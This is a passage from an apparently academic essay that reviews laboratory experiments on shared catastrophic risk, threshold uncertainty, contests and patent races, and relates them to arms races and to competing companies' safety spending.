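Other experimenters have studied shared losses, mostly with climate change in mind. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40 to keep or pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the group paid in less than €120, there was a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, that everyone in it would lose whatever they had kept. Five of the ten groups facing a 90 percent risk reached the target, compared with one in ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

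Most of this pattern makes economic sense. A member who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep €4 at a risk of 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. The failure of half the groups at 90 percent needs explaining, because every member would have been better off had the group succeeded. Still, these players responded to the size of the danger, while Fernández Domingos and Han's players hardly distinguished between 60 and 90 percent. The shared loss may be the reason, but the two games differ in too many other ways to be sure.

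Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, but competitors developing a new technology usually don't. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested what happens when a group doesn't know where the danger begins. They put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a number drawn at random from a range centred on 150.

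Their prediction comes from the value of the last chip. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1/range. That is worth 15/range euros to the person who buys it, and an expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return. If everyone else is doing their share, buying the last chip is worthwhile only when

15 / range ≥ 0.95,

or when the range is no wider than about 15.8 chips. The group as a whole would gain from buying enough chips to be certain of safety in all five versions, but self-interest should support this only in the first two.

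| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. In the last three rows, one group had a 7 percent chance and the rest had none. The change between the second and third rows strongly supports the theory, because the average threshold and the size of the loss were the same in both.

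An earlier experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe undermined cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. This is closer to the position of engineers with a new weapon, who can rarely estimate the probability that the danger starts at any given point.

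Polborn's race model also has a hidden threshold, but the most reckless competitor determines whether everyone crosses it, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg added up the contributions of all ten players. Their game also had no winner and no prize for the fastest. Players who contributed less saved some money but did not get ahead of anyone.

Gan's calculations suggest why studying the contest and the shared danger separately could be misleading. In the three-company scenario with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, each company devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research. Without a prize for arriving early, that share falls to 0.33 percent and the risk to 12 percent. If the prize remains but each company accounts for all the danger it creates, the share is 3.1 percent and the risk is 33 percent. The two pressures multiply in the model because a company that counts only a third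 of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same gain. An experiment with only one of these pressures might therefore find modest carelessness even if both together would produce a great deal. A better experiment would include both a prize for finishing first and a loss that everyone shares.

### Contests and patent races

Economists have run many experiments on contests that carry no risk of catastrophe. The most common type is the Tullock contest, in which players spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize. This is the model that seemed to fit the Soviet design bureaus. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta 2018) reports that average spending across 30 such experiments was 72 percent higher than the theory predicts. With two players and a prize of 100, each would spend 43 instead of 25, for a total of 86.

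One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta had players compete for a prize worth nothing, and those who spent money on it also spent more when the prize was real. In a risky race, a wish to win for its own sake would make losing feel worse, raising enmity above what the material stakes imply. Sheremeta also mentions mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to earn more than the other players. Experienced officials may be less prone to some of these than students are, so the 72 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for governments.

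The theory is much better at predicting the direction of changes. Players spend more when the prize is larger and less when luck matters more, which fits the prediction about decisiveness. Weaker players spend less against a stronger one, and total spending falls as the players become more unequal, which fits the prediction about closeness. Adding players raises total spending, though each may spend less. If giving up safety works like spending money, these results support three of the race models' predictions. But people may treat the two differently, because spending money is a certain loss to the spender, while skipping a precaution usually does no harm but occasionally ruins everybody.

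Experiments on patent races, in which players invest over several rounds, support the theory less consistently. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Zizzo) found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, contrary to the model being tested, and that investment mostly did not respond to the gap as predicted. *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) found that players reacted much less to rule changes than the theory predicts. In the theory, a small change can decide whether competition continues or one firm stays ahead permanently.

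Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, got results closer to the theory. They set the starting positions, so being ahead at the start did not indicate a more aggressive player. Tied players invested most, then leaders, then followers. This seems to conflict with the idea that laggards are the reckless ones, and with the finding that weightlifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. Whether a laggard gives up or gambles may depend on whether haste also reduces a loser's payoff. Investors pay even if they lose, so a follower who expects to lose has good reason to stop. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, Unsafe choices did not reduce the loser's payoff.

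A state that loses a weapons race has still spent its budget, but it may never use the dangerous technology it was building. If its own tests were dangerous, it bore that risk as well, and the laboratory evidence would then give less reason to expect a state that is behind to act recklessly. Historians could examine how dangerous such tests were.

### Between the laboratory and the archive

An experiment can show that a mechanism operates under certain conditions, but historians need archives to establish whether those conditions held in a particular race. For example, players in the online race could copy each other's safety choices because they saw them after every round. The Manhattan Project couldn't see the safety choices of German laboratories, so copying can't explain its shortcuts. Copying is more plausible in the Soviet bomb programme, because Soviet agents were sending home details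 of the American one. If Soviet managers dropped a precaution soon after learning that the Americans had done without it, they may have been copying a rival, or they may have concluded that the precaution was unnecessary. A historian would need to know their reasons to tell which.

Experimenters can also use history to decide what to test. In the race models and in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, nobody is badly wrong about who is ahead, but American officials were wrong about Germany until late 1944 and about Soviet missiles until 1961. An experimenter could give players reports of their rival's position, warn them that some would be false, and correct the false ones in a randomly chosen round. Because the timing would be random, no outside event, such as a war, could explain a change in behaviour.

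If players took more care soon after learning that they were well ahead, historians would have better reason to expect the Manhattan Project's records to show precautions being restored in the winter of 1944–45. If players carried on as before, a historian who found such precautions should look harder for another cause, such as an accident or a new safety officer. The experimenter should also try teams that must agree on each choice, since governments decide that way and, as Sheremeta reports, groups overspend in contests even more than individuals do.
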